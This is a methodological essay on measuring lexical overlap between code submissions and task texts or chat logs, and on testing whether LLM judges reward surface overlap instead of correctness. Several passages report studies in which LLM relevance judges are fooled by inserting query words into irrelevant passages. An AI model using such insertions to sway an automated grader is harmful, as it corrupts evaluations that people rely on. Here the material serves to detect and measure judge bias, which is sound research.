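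After lowercasing, the longest passage that the even-numbers task and program share is "return" with the space after it, which is 7 of the program's 61 characters, or 0.11. For the verbatim copy, the share is 1. The researcher can print the shared passage and see whether it is a copied function or a common phrase. But changing one word in the middle of a copied program roughly halves the result, although containment of five-word sequences would hardly change.

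The table compares the measures on the two cases. A high NED means the texts are far apart, while high values of the other measures mean they are close.

| Measure | Even-numbers program | 300-character verbatim copy |
|---|---|---|
| NED | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Jaccard similarity of words | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Containment of words | 0.56 | 1 |
| Containment of two-word sequences | 0 | 1 |
| Longest common substring, as a share of the code | 0.11 | 1 |

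NED can't separate the two cases, and Jaccard similarity puts them in the wrong order.

None of these measures depends on whether the program works. Changing the final `0` to `1` makes the even-numbers program add up the odd numbers instead. The word scores stay the same because digits aren't words, and NED and the longest common substring stay the same because neither digit occurs in the task text.

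All of the measures also miss copying when enough of the surface text has been changed. If the context contains code, a tool that compares the structure of programs can help. Riddell and colleagues used Dolos, a plagiarism detector that parses programs into syntax trees before matching them. For one pair of functions that differed mainly in their names, the character-level similarity was 79 out of 100 and the structural similarity was 93. In another pair, the matching program was almost entirely commented out, so the character-level similarity was 91 but the structural similarity was 0. They therefore took the higher of the two scores for each pair. Structural comparison doesn't work when the task text is prose, which has no program syntax tree.

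### Comments, starter code, keywords and sample inputs

The main overlap figure should include comments if they were in the copy of the program the judge read. A second figure without comments shows how much of the overlap comes from them. In the letter-sorting program from the previous section, a single comment supplied nearly all of the shared words.

The researcher should delete any starter code from the solution before measuring overlap, because the task text gives it to everyone. If the even-numbers task ended with the line `def sum_even(nums):`, word containment would rise from 5/9 to 6/9 and two-word containment from 0 to 3/12, even though the programmer hadn't chosen to borrow anything. The researcher should also note how many characters were removed.

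*SACL* (Gupta, Ganesh Lakshmy and Xie, 2025) provides indirect evidence of how much lexical overlap varies between benchmarks. Gupta and colleagues tested a search model that finds the right program for a task description. On MBPP, a set of 974 short Python tasks, removing docstrings and comments cut the model's success rate from 98.6% to 62.4%. On HumanEval the same change made almost no difference, and the success rate was still 98.8%. They attribute this to the HumanEval descriptions, which contain the same function signatures as the programs. When they also replaced the function names with placeholders, success on HumanEval fell to 54.3%. An overlap score on HumanEval therefore partly measures the signature that the benchmark provides.

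Keywords such as `return` and `in` are also English words, and Python programmers can hardly avoid using them. Excluding them seems right for a measure of borrowed vocabulary, but this doesn't always lower the score. The even-numbers program has five keywords, only two of which occur in the task. Excluding all five leaves sum, even, nums and x, and all but x come from the task, so containment rises from 0.56 to 0.75. Very common English words such as "the" and "of" matter less for containment because they seldom occur in code. Diera and colleagues computed Jaccard similarity both with and without keywords and common words. Java had the highest raw overlap with English descriptions, ahead of Python and Ruby.

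Sample inputs should stay in the task text if the judge saw them. But the word measures above ignore digits, so they can't detect a program that only stores the sample answers. A separate containment score for numbers and quoted strings would detect one. For example, if the task text includes a sample in which the list 1, 2, 3, 4 gives 6, and a program checks for exactly that list and returns 6, all five numbers in the program come from the sample. A match on only one or two small numbers, like 0, 1 or 2, is weak evidence of this because so many programs that properly solve the task also contain them.

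### Which measures to report

Two containment scores cover most of what a study of overlap needs:

- **Word containment** (w = 1), with names split and keywords removed, measures how much of the program's vocabulary comes from the task text.
- **Sequence containment** (w = 5), with keywords and digits kept, measures copied passages. Five words are probably enough against prose. A log that contains other code calls for longer sequences, perhaps ten words, because a stock phrase like `for i in range(n)` already has five.

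Both measures are shares of the program, so a long task text or log doesn't make the program look more distant. A longer text can still raise both scores by chance because it contains more words to match, and this affects word containment more. The longest common substring is still useful for inspecting high scores by eye. NED is useful mainly for comparison with earlier studies, and anyone who reports it should also give its floor, 1 − m/n.

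Averages of these scores can hide a small number of copied submissions. If 10 of 200 submissions are verbatim copies from a log and the other 190 share no passage with it, the mean sequence containment is 0.05 and the median is 0. A histogram, or a count of submissions above a stated threshold such as 0.8, shows the ten copies. The researcher should also report scores separately for each task, because all submissions to a task are compared with the same text, and a wordy task statement will raise word containment for all of them.

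A score also needs a baseline, since any program shares some words with any text. One option is to compare each program with the texts of all the other tasks. If a program's word containment is 0.56 with its own task and around 0.50 with the others, most of the overlap is ordinary vocabulary. Gupta and colleagues made a stricter comparison in the other direction, measuring each task description's word overlap with the right program and with the wrong program that overlapped most. On MBPP, after they removed the docstrings and replaced the names with placeholders, the right program had less overlap on average than the best-matching wrong one.

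## What a high lexical distance rules out and what it leaves open

Researchers sometimes report a high lexical distance as evidence that surface overlap doesn't explain a model's answers. Applied to an LLM judge, the full argument has four steps:

1. The code and the text beside it are far apart as strings.
2. So the code copies little from that text.
3. A judge can't reward copying that didn't happen, so copying doesn't explain its verdicts.
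4. So the verdicts reflect an understanding of what the program does.

Only step 1 is a measurement. Step 2 depends on the measure, and step 4 assumes that a judge that doesn't reward copying must understand the code.

### Where the argument appears

The first version of the contest study, *LLM-as-a-Judge for Human-AI Co-Creation* (Amin, Watanobe and colleagues, 2026), takes the argument as far as step 3. For the 36 held-out submissions, the NED between the participants' chat logs and the code averaged 0.9819, with a standard deviation of 0.0160. Amin and colleagues took this as a sign that the patterns in their results were "not driven by trivial overlap". But they also called such a value "expected" when comparing natural language with code. If almost any log and any program would score about 0.98, the score reflects how the two kinds of text differ and isn't evidence for or against the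 judges.

The figure also leaves out the task text, because the judges in that version received only a problem identifier. The 36 pairs involve at most 15 different logs, one per participant. The revised version defines NED only for successive revisions of a prompt or a program.

A Korean physics benchmark uses small edit distances rather than large ones. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday Physics in Korean Contexts*, wrote 181 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer that differ in only a few words. One question asks how to keep a traditional underfloor heating system going. Both answers recommend adding firewood regularly, but one says to keep the flames strong and the other to keep the fire steady. The Levenshtein distance between a question's two answers is usually small, and Jeong and colleagues conclude that models have to rely on "a deep semantic understanding" to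 choose between them.

Jeong and colleagues then ran a more direct test by hiding the question. Three GPT models saw only the two answers and picked the right one for 122 to 130 of the 181 questions (67% to 72%), whereas guessing would get about 90. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge the bias but argue that a model still needs to see the question to score high. That seems fair, since the best model reached 92% with the question, but three small models that also saw it scored below 67%.

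Jeong and colleagues had already used the same three GPT models to screen the questions for this problem while building the benchmark. They removed the 234 of 551 items that at least one model answered correctly when shown only the answers. During the screening, the models could reply that the answer couldn't be determined. In the later test they had to choose, and they did much better than chance. So the cue remained despite the small edit distance and the screening. It presumably lies in the few words that differ, since advice to keep a fire steady may sound more sensible than advice to keep it strong, whatever the question is.

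One study thus uses a large distance to argue against shortcuts, and the other uses a small one. The studies don't contradict each other because they compare different pairs of texts. But a distance is evidence against a shortcut only if the shortcut would have produced a different distance.

The Hebrew reading test HeQ makes a more modest use of overlap. Cohen and colleagues wanted questions that a model couldn't answer by finding the sentence with the same words, so they considered overlap when selecting question writers and gave the writers feedback on it. They also compared the finished dataset with SQuAD, a well-known English reading test, and found that HeQ had less overlap, both between question and passage and between question and answer. This comparison provides a reference point, which the contest figure lacks, but an imperfect one. Hebrew attaches prepositions and articles to the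 word they belong to, so if the comparison counted whole words, some of the difference may come from the language.

Cohen and colleagues also graded their questions. A "good" question has different wording from the relevant sentence, while a "gold" question requires inference. For example, one gold question asks who scored the first goal in a cup final, and the passage mentions only a goal that made the score 1–0. Under these definitions, a question can be lexically distant from its source and still need no inference, which is the gap before step 4. Answer position is another possible shortcut, because the answers tend to come early in the passage and a model could exploit that without matching any words.

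### How far apart unrelated texts are

Interpreting a distance requires a baseline, and the simplest is the distance between two random strings. Each string has n characters, drawn uniformly from an alphabet of k characters. The characters that a set of edits leaves unchanged form a common subsequence, a series that appears in both strings in the same order, possibly with gaps. So if the longest common subsequence has fewer than ℓ characters, turning one string into the other takes more than n − ℓ edits.

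The expected number of ways to choose ℓ positions in each string so that all the characters match is

$$\binom{n}{\ell}^2 k^{-\ell}\;\le\;\left(\frac{e^2n^2}{\ell^2 k}\right)^{\ell}$$

When ℓ is larger than en/√k, the expression in brackets is below 1 and the bound shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer. So the NED of two long random strings is almost certainly at least about 1 − e/√k. Comparing the strings position by position gives an upper limit of 1 − 1/k on the expected NED. For an alphabet of 64 characters, the lower limit is about 0.66 and the upper limit is 0.98.

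Chvátal and Sankoff proved in 1975 that as strings get longer, the share of their length taken up by the longest common subsequence approaches a constant for each alphabet size. Kiwi, Loebl and Matoušek showed in 2005 that this constant is close to 2/√k for a large alphabet of k symbols. This sharper estimate would raise the lower figure from 0.66 to about 0.75.

A NED of 0.8 or 0.9 is therefore normal for unrelated strings. Unlike in random strings, some characters in English and code are much more common than others, which produces more accidental matches and lowers the distance. The texts also differ in length, which raises it. These effects are hard to calculate, so it's better to estimate the baseline from the study's own texts.

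### Comparing matched pairs with shuffled pairs

The researcher measures the lexical distance between each program and its own task text (matched pairs), then between each program and the texts of other tasks (shuffled pairs). Every pair consists of one English text and one program, so the general differences between English and code are present in both groups. Any difference between the groups comes from the link between a program and its task.

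Take these three task texts:

- Return the sum of the even numbers in the list nums.
- Return the longest word in the string text.
- Count the vowels in the string text.

And these programs:

```
def sum_even(nums): return sum(x for x in nums if x % 2 == 0)
def longest_word(text): return max(text.split(), key=len)
def count_vowels(text): return sum(c in "aeiou" for c in text)
```

The table gives the word containment of each program in each task text, with names split and keywords removed.

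| Program | Even-numbers task | Longest-word task | Vowel task |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sum_even` | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| `longest_word` | 0 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| `count_vowels` | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

The matched pairs average 0.56 and the shuffled pairs 0.08. These programs share vocabulary with their own tasks, so a judge could use that overlap when grading.

With real submissions, the researcher can repeat the shuffle a thousand times and count how often the shuffled average reaches the matched one. Submissions to the same problem should move together, because they aren't independent. In the contest data, for example, the researcher would reassign the 13 task texts and leave the 517 submissions in their groups.

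Chat logs need a different shuffle, one that compares each program with the logs of other participants who attempted the same problem. A program will share more vocabulary with a log about its own problem than with one about another problem, even if the programmer copied nothing, and this comparison removes most of that effect. If a program shares far more word sequences with its own programmer's log than with the others, copying is the likely reason. The copying could have gone in either direction, since participants also paste their own code into the chat.

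If matched and shuffled pairs score the same, the measure may be too insensitive to detect overlap. Pasting a program into its log and measuring again is a quick way to check. With a short program and a long log, NED will hardly change, while the containment of five-word sequences will rise to 1. A researcher who reports that matched and shuffled pairs look alike should also report this check.

### What an average can hide

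The full contest logs contained exact copies of most of the submitted programs, but the average distance of 0.98 gave no hint of this.

The standard deviation supports a slightly stronger conclusion than the average does. By Samuelson's inequality, no value in a sample of 36 can lie more than about 5.8 standard deviations from the mean. With a mean of 0.9819 and a standard deviation of 0.0160, every pair must have scored at least about 0.89.

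Because NED depends on length, a program that makes up less than 11% of the log can be an exact copy of text in the log and still score above 0.89. In a 12,000-character log, this applies to programs of up to about 1,300 characters, which is long enough for many contest solutions. If the distances came from the full logs instead of the capped ones, it would apply to even longer programs.

### The same distance for every judge

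Lexical distance depends only on the judge's input. In the first version of the contest study, all four judges received identical requests, so any distance computed from those requests is the same for all four. But the judges barely agreed with each other beyond chance, so their verdicts were close to guessing. Copying may well not have driven those verdicts, but there was also little sign of understanding for step 4 to explain.

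The revised study shows more directly that judges can use the same text differently. Amin and colleagues kept the problem statement in the prompt and compared grading with and without the participant's log. The log raised ROC-AUC by 0.076 for Claude (95% interval 0.034 to 0.120) and by 0.067 for the OpenAI judge (0.030 to 0.106). They couldn't detect a change for DeepSeek or Gemini. So at least two of the judges used something in the logs, which could have been an earlier draft, a participant's remark about a failed attempt or a useful explanation of the algorithm. The distance between log and code doesn't show which of these it was.

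A judge may also give some words more weight than others. Suppose a long program has 80 distinct words and shares only two with its task, both from the function name `shortest_path`. Its word containment is low, at 0.025, but overlap still decides the verdict if the judge passes the program because of that function name.

A judge can also take shortcuts that involve no overlap. Amin and colleagues cite earlier work in which LLM judges favoured longer responses, responses in a particular position, or text resembling what the judge itself would write. A judge that preferred long programs would do so at any lexical distance. Step 4 requires ruling out all such shortcuts, not only copying.

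### Distant texts with a close relation

Two texts can share no words and still correspond line by line, as pseudocode and its translation into code do. This becomes a problem for grading when the pseudocode is wrong. Take the task "Count the days, after the first, that were warmer than every earlier day." In the chat log, an AI tool proposes a plan: "Starting from the second day, add one whenever the temperature exceeds the previous day's." The participant submits this program:

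```
def f(t):
    return sum(b > a for a, b in zip(t, t[1:]))
```

The program follows the plan exactly, but the plan compares each day only with the day before. For temperatures of 3, 1 and 2, the program returns 1 when the correct answer is 0. Its word containment is 0 in both the task and the plan. A judge that checks the code against the plan would still accept it, and the context would cause that false acceptance even though none of its text matches the code.

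Translation between human languages has a similar effect. A Japanese task text and a program with English names share almost no characters, even if every name is a literal translation of a phrase in the task. A model that reads both languages could match the names to the phrases about as easily as if both were in English.

Code can also be a rewritten version of other code. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, measured how often models reproduce functions from their training data in rewritten form. They gave each model the start of a function, let it write the rest, and compared the result with the original both textually and functionally. The textual comparison used BLEU with a threshold of 0.75. For the functional comparison, a coding agent generated ten inputs, ran both functions on them and checked whether at least 80%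 of the results matched. To separate memorization from ordinary skill, they also required that an earlier version of the model, not yet trained on that data, didn't reproduce the function.

For the largest model, text similarity missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test flagged. One original function contained fixed values for particular cities, and the model reproduced its logic in a completely different structure, with a BLEU score of 0.26 and matching results on 80% of the inputs. Conversely, 66.9% of the functions flagged for similar text did not behave the same.

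The exact percentages depend on the thresholds. A BLEU score of 0.7 counts as a miss here, though most readers would notice the resemblance. The execution test is also strict. An input counts only if the outputs, exceptions and side effects all match, so a small difference in formatting can make two very similar functions look different. Text similarity still helped predict whether two functions behaved alike, and every metric that Meeus and colleagues tried had a ROC-AUC above 0.80. But when they allowed only 1% false positives, the textual metrics found 26% to 29% of the functionally similar pairs.

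A large lexical distance between the submission and any code in a chat log doesn't show that the log lacks the solution. The log may contain the same algorithm with different names and structure, and a judge could recognise it.

Meeus and colleagues also tested LLM judges on this task, and the best one found 68% of the functionally similar pairs at the same 1% false-positive rate. It must therefore have used more than the textual metrics could measure. That is decent evidence of some ability to read code, and it comes from comparing the judge's scores with execution results, which a lexical distance can't replace. The result depended on the prompt, and the same model found only 37% with the worst one. The judge was also comparing two programs, which is different from checking one program against a task text.

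### Metrics that do follow the surface

Direct evidence shows that surface similarity affects the scores some automatic graders give. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, Dristi and Dwyer (2025) examined four metrics that score a program by comparing it with a reference solution. These metrics are meant to estimate whether the two programs do the same thing without running them. Dristi and Dwyer found that all four were strongly biased towards surface features.

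They also explain why such a bias can go unnoticed. The datasets that researchers use to evaluate these metrics contain few pairs that look alike but behave differently, or look different but behave alike, so a metric that responds only to appearance can do well.

To fix this, Dristi and Dwyer built LoCaL (short for "Looks Can Lie"), a benchmark of 3,117 pairs of programs that concentrates on these misleading cases. They scored each pair by differential fuzzing, which runs both programs on many automatically generated inputs and compares the outputs. For comparison, they also rescored pairs of Python programs from three existing datasets the same way, so that a difference in scoring couldn't explain a difference in performance. All four metrics did significantly worse on LoCaL.

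These metrics aren't LLM judges reading a task text, so the result doesn't show that such judges share the bias. It does show that a useful test set should contain broken programs that look right. A collection of ordinary submissions may include very few of them, and a judge's accuracy on it would then reveal little about how much the judge relies on the code's appearance. A high average lexical distance doesn't indicate how many such programs the collection contains.

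### What low overlap on every submission establishes

Overlap measurements can still rule out a reward for long verbatim copying. If the longest common substring of a program and its prompt is 25 characters, the program contains no verbatim passage of more than 25 characters from that prompt. If no submission in a dataset exceeds that length, the judge can't have rewarded long verbatim copying there, however it works internally. Similarly, a sequence containment score of 0 with w = 5 means that the program and the prompt have no run of five words in common.

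Unlike NED, the longest common substring is barely affected by the length of the texts. If two randomly chosen characters match with probability p, then texts of m and n characters have about mnp<sup>L</sup> matching runs of length L by chance. This number falls to 1 at

$$L=\frac{\ln(mn)}{\ln(1/p)}$$

For a 300-character program, a 12,000-character log and a match probability of 1 in 15, L is about 6. Making the log ten times longer adds only one character to L. Real texts share longer runs because they share whole words and stock phrases, but a 100-character match would still stand out in a log of any realistic length.

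A high lexical distance rules out only verbatim copying, since renaming a variable can hide a copy from both measures. When the context contains code, replacing every name in both texts with the same placeholder before measuring would catch the simplest cases.

A high lexical distance describes only the submissions the researcher measured. If none of 200 independent submissions contains a long copied passage, the true rate among similar submissions could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. With 36 submissions, the limit is about 8%. Repeated attempts by the same person aren't independent, so the uncertainty in a contest dataset would be larger.

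Within those limits, the check is worth doing because it takes little computing time and can reveal a serious mistake in the prompt, such as a log that contains the submitted program. A researcher could then report that no submission shares a passage of more than, say, 40 characters with the judge's prompt once starter code is removed. That would rule out long verbatim passages as an explanation for the verdicts, but shared names, rewritten code and plans in the context could still influence them.

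## Testing whether overlap predicts the judge's mistakes

Testing whether overlap predicts a judge's mistakes takes three values for each submission: its overlap with the task text, the judge's verdict and the execution verdict. Any study that scores a judge already has both verdicts, so the test requires no extra judge calls. The difficulty is choosing which programs to compare.

### Why accepted programs can share more wording without any bias

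The obvious analysis compares how often the judge accepts programs with high and low overlap. In an invented example, a judge grades 200 correct programs and 200 wrong ones. Correct programs tend to share more wording with their tasks, so 140 of the correct programs and 60 of the wrong ones have high overlap. The judge accepts 90% of the correct programs and 30% of the wrong ones, regardless of overlap.

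| Programs the judge accepts | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 126 of 140 (90%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Wrong programs | 18 of 60 (30%) | 42 of 140 (30%) |
| All programs | 144 of 200 (72%) | 96 of 200 (48%) |

The judge accepts 72% of the high-overlap programs and 48% of the low-overlap ones. Overlap itself has no effect on the judge's decisions; the rates differ only because more of the high-overlap programs are correct.

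Counting both kinds of mistake together is no better. The judge makes 32 mistakes on the high-overlap programs (16%) and 48 on the low-overlap ones (24%), so overlap seems to make it more accurate.

The raw comparison can also hide a real effect. Suppose weaker programmers copy more from the statement, so that 140 of the wrong programs have high overlap and only 60 of the correct ones do. This judge favours overlap, accepting 45% of wrong programs with high overlap but 25% of those with low overlap, and 95% of correct programs with high overlap but 85% of those with low overlap. Overall, it still accepts a smaller share of high-overlap programs (60%) than of low-overlap ones (67%).

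### Error rates by overlap

The comparison has to hold correctness fixed. Among programs that fail their tests, the researcher compares the false acceptance rate at high and low overlap:

$$\Delta_{\text{FA}}=P(\text{accept}\mid\text{fail, high overlap})-P(\text{accept}\mid\text{fail, low overlap})$$

Among programs that pass, applying the same subtraction to rejections gives the difference in false rejection, Δ<sub>FR</sub>. Both differences are zero in the first example. A judge that rewards overlap should have a positive Δ<sub>FA</sub> and a negative Δ<sub>FR</sub>, though one of them may be too small to see. For example, if the judge already accepts 99% of correct programs, overlap can reduce its false rejections only slightly.

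Some studies combine the two rates into one score. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which tests whether LLM reviewers notice that a cited clause is no longer in force, takes the share of faults caught and subtracts the share of matched correct answers wrongly flagged. This score summarizes skill well, since a judge that rejects everything gets zero, but it can miss an effect of overlap. For example, a judge might accept 45% of wrong programs and 95% of correct ones at high overlap, but 30% and 80% at low overlap. It would score 50 points in both groups, even though overlap raises both acceptance rates by 15 points.

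A gap also needs an interval. Suppose the judge accepts 45 of 100 wrong programs with high overlap and 30 of 100 with low overlap. The gap is 15 points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45\times0.55}{100}+\frac{0.30\times0.70}{100}}\approx0.068$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 2 to 28 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to a near doubling of the false acceptance rate. With the same rates and only 30 programs per group, the interval would run from about −9 to 39 points, so the direction of the effect would be uncertain.

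Even 100 per group is rather few. If the true gap is 15 points, a study of that size has only about a 60% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 160 wrong programs per group, and narrowing the interval to 5 points either side takes about 700. These figures assume independent programs, which submissions to the same problem are not. If each group of 100 consists of ten programs for each of ten problems, and verdicts within a problem have a correlation of 0.1, the group is worth

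$$\frac{100}{1+(10-1)\times0.1}\approx53$$

independent programs. The interval for the 15-point gap then runs from about −3 to 33. The loss is smaller if every problem supplies both high- and low-overlap programs, because the researcher can compare them within the problem.

It makes sense to split the programs into high- and low-overlap groups at each problem's own median overlap. The researcher should fix this split before looking at the verdicts, because trying several cut-offs and reporting the largest gap between the groups will often produce an apparent effect by chance.

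Errors in the tests can bring the original problem back. Suppose that in the first example 10% of the wrong programs pass because the tests are weak. The researcher counts these 20 programs as correct, and 14 of them have low overlap. The judge still rejects 70% of the 20, so the apparent false rejection rate becomes about 12% at high overlap and 21% at low overlap. The weak tests cause this whole difference, even though the judge appears to penalise unfamiliar wording. The false acceptance rate stays at 30% in both groups. When tests are weak, false acceptance is the safer rate to rely on, and a researcher who finds a gap in false rejection should check some of the rejected programs by hand.

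### Query words and relevance judges

Researchers in search have made this comparison on real data, with relevance labels from human assessors in place of execution verdicts. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, ran nine LLMs on 4,222 passages. They noticed that passages the LLMs wrongly accepted often contained the query's words without answering it, so they measured the average share of query words in each kind of passage. These are the results for three of the judges:

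| Judge | Not relevant, accepted | Not relevant, rejected | Relevant, accepted | Relevant, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

All nine judges made mistakes in the pattern that overlap bias would produce. The non-relevant passages they accepted contained more of the query than the non-relevant ones they rejected, and the relevant passages they rejected contained less of it than the relevant ones they accepted.

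Alaofi and colleagues then inserted query words into passages that were certainly not relevant, including strings of 100 random words. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of the random strings containing the full query as perfectly relevant. GPT-4o did much better, especially on the random strings. But in the ordinary data, the passages GPT-4o wrongly accepted contained a larger share of query words than those wrongly accepted by any other judge.

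So the size of the pattern in ordinary data was a poor guide to how easily inserted words fooled a judge, probably in part because a passage containing most of a query is often nearly relevant. The human scale had a grade for passages that are related to the query but don't answer it, and the analysis counted those as not relevant. A slightly lenient judge will accept some of them for their content, and they also happen to share many words with the query. Strictness probably matters too, because a strict judge wrongly accepts only the passages that seem most relevant, and those tend to have the highest overlap. With that prompt, GPT-4o labelled 32% of passages relevant, about the same as the human assessors, while Command-R+ labelled 84%.

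A wrong program that fails one test in fifty may also share more vocabulary with the task than one that fails most tests, and a judge may accept it because it is almost right rather than because of the shared vocabulary. Researchers with individual test results can avoid this problem by comparing programs that pass a similar share of the tests. In contest data, they can at least separate programs that give wrong answers from those that are just too slow.

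Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, reached a different conclusion from Alaofi and colleagues. They took non-relevant Wikipedia articles that search systems had ranked in the top 100 and measured each article's similarity to the query with BM25, a standard search score based on shared words. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly judged about 70% of these articles relevant. The rank correlation between its relevance scores and BM25 was 0.26 on one collection and 0.28 on the other. They concluded that shared words were not strongly associated with the model's false acceptances.

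That conclusion seems too reassuring. In the invented case of 45 against 30 acceptances per 100, overlap raises false acceptance by half, yet the correlation between overlap and acceptance is only 0.15. A correlation of 0.26 could therefore accompany a gap large enough to matter. The choice of articles also makes a correlation harder to find, because articles that reach the top 100 mostly share a good deal with the query already, so overlap varies less among them. On the other hand, some of the correlation may come from articles that are nearly relevant.

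Low overlap can also cause errors. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, one version of the inserted sentence answered the query without using any of its words. Most of the four small models then gave the passage a middling grade and rarely the top one. The equivalent error for code is rejecting a correct program because its names share no words with the task.

### Adding length, difficulty and author type

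High- and low-overlap programs differ in other ways that could affect the verdict. A logistic regression can take several of them into account at once:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{overlap}+\beta_2\,\text{correct}+\beta_3\,(\text{overlap}\times\text{correct})+\beta_4\log(\text{length})+\beta_5\,\text{difficulty}+\beta_6\,\text{AI-written}$$

Here "correct" is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. For a wrong program, the terms with β<sub>2</sub> and β<sub>3</sub> are zero, so β<sub>1</sub> is the effect of overlap on false acceptance. For a correct program, the effect of overlap is β<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>3</sub>. Leaving out the product term would force the two effects to be equal, but they may well differ.

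The coefficients are in log odds. With 45 acceptances per 100 at high overlap and 30 per 100 at low overlap, the odds of acceptance are 45/55, or 0.82, and 30/70, or 0.43. The odds ratio is 1.9, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 3.4. Without further controls, β<sub>1</sub> would be the logarithm of 1.9, about 0.65. Odds ratios tend to be hard to interpret, so it helps to convert the fitted model back into acceptance rates at high and low overlap.

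Each control guards against a particular mistake:

- **Length.** Long programs contain more helper names that the task text doesn't, which lowers containment. LLM judges may also favour or distrust long programs for their own reasons.
- **Difficulty.** A judge may reject more programs for a hard problem, and hard problems may have longer statements with more words to match. The share of participants who failed the problem is a simple measure.
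- **Author type.** AI tools tend to write descriptive names and comments. If a judge prefers that style, or recognises text like its own, overlap will get the credit unless the model includes who wrote the program.

Giving every problem its own intercept is stronger than controlling for difficulty, because it removes the effect of everything that all submissions to a problem share, including the wording of the statement. The drawback is that problems where the judge accepts every program, or none, contribute nothing to the estimate of overlap's effect.

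The standard errors should be clustered by problem, to allow for correlation among submissions to the same problem. The usual formulas tend to give intervals that are too narrow when there are fewer than several dozen clusters, so a permutation test is probably better for a dataset with as few problems as the contest data. The researcher keeps one submission per participant and problem, then shuffles the overlap scores among programs with the same problem and execution verdict a thousand times, refitting the model after each shuffle. If the real β<sub>1</sub> is larger than nearly all those from the shuffled data, chance is an unlikely explanation.

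If the judge returns a probability, the researcher can also compare the average scores of wrong programs at different levels of overlap, provided the scores vary. The small models in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* assigned more than 95% probability to their answers to a yes-or-no relevance question even when they were wrong, which leaves little room for overlap to change the scores.

Controlling for every available variable would be a mistake. A judge's own readability score may already reflect the shared names, so controlling for it would remove part of the effect under study. Any list of controls will also be incomplete. Careful programmers may both choose names from the task text and lay out their code clearly, and unless someone has measured both habits, separating their effects requires an experiment that edits the code rather than a regression.

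### Judges that see too little

Another approach is to withhold information that a proper judge would need and see how well the verdicts can still be predicted. This method comes from research on natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Nobody should be able to answer from the hypothesis alone.

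*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reported that a simple classifier could often predict how a hypothesis related to its premise from the hypothesis alone. The classifier counted single words and word pairs and got 67% right on the SNLI dataset, where guessing gets about a third. The people who wrote the hypotheses had habits, such as using "not" to create a contradiction. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) argued that an inference worth testing should depend on both sentences. Its hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019).

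When testing a judge of code, we can withhold either the task text or the program. A code-only judge sees the program without the task text. It can legitimately do better than chance, because some programs crash on any input and some are visibly unfinished. It can also guess the task from names such as `longest_word`, so it should do better on programs with high overlap. If a judge that sees both inputs is barely more accurate than the code-only judge, it is probably not checking the program against the requirements.

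A task-only judge receives the problem statement without the program, so it can only estimate how hard the problem is. Suppose 80 of 100 submissions pass on an easy problem and 20 of 100 pass on a hard one. If the judge gives every easy-problem submission the same high score and every hard-problem submission the same low score, its ROC-AUC across both problems is 0.80, higher than any judge reached in the contest study. Within each problem, its ROC-AUC is 0.5. A full judge's ROC-AUC across problems therefore means little unless it is compared with a task-only judge's on the same submissions.

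A researcher can build these baselines by prompting the judge LLM with part of the input or by training a small classifier on that part. Prompting shows what the judge can infer from the partial input without further training. The classifier can learn patterns that exist only in this dataset, which matters if anyone will train a judge on the data. It needs to be trained and tested on different problems, or it may memorise which problems are hard.

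Even if both partial judges do badly, overlap could still be swaying the full judge. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) used an artificial dataset to show that partial-input models can miss this kind of shortcut. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, so that neither sentence alone revealed the label but a model with both could score perfectly. They found a milder version in SNLI, where a hypothesis-only model scored 70.1% and adding just the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, though a noun like "camera" gives a human reader almost no information about the answer. The full model scored 88.3%.

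Overlap is this kind of pattern because it exists only between the program and the task text. Checking whether a name in the program comes from the task statement requires both texts, and a code-only or task-only judge is given just one.

### An overlap-only classifier and the cases it gets wrong

The overlap-only classifier receives the overlap measurements but not the task text or the solution. Its inputs could be word containment, five-word containment and the longest common substring as a share of the code. The researcher trains it on some problems to predict the execution verdict and tests it on others. If it does no better than chance, overlap doesn't indicate correctness in this dataset, and relying on it wouldn't make a judge more accurate. If it does well, a judge could also do well by relying on overlap, so the judge's overall accuracy doesn't show that it reads the code.

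The useful programs are then the ones that the classifier gets wrong, which are wrong programs with high overlap and correct programs with low overlap. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, call a judge's accuracy on such cases its residual accuracy. In the first invented example, a classifier that accepts every high-overlap program is right about 280 of the 400 programs, or 70%. The judge is right about 320, or 80%, which is not a large improvement. But on the 120 programs that the classifier gets wrong, the judge accepts 54 of the 60 correct programs and rejects 42 of the 60 wrong ones, so it is right about 96 of them, which is also 80%. The judge does equally well where overlap is misleading, as it should if overlap has no effect on it. A judge that relied only on overlap would get none of the 120 right.

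Xu and Gao used this measure on LLM judges that look for the step where an AI agent went wrong. On one benchmark, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that read only the words of the current step each found 82 of 163 errors, but they had only 36 in common. GPT-4.1 found 57% of the errors that the classifier missed.

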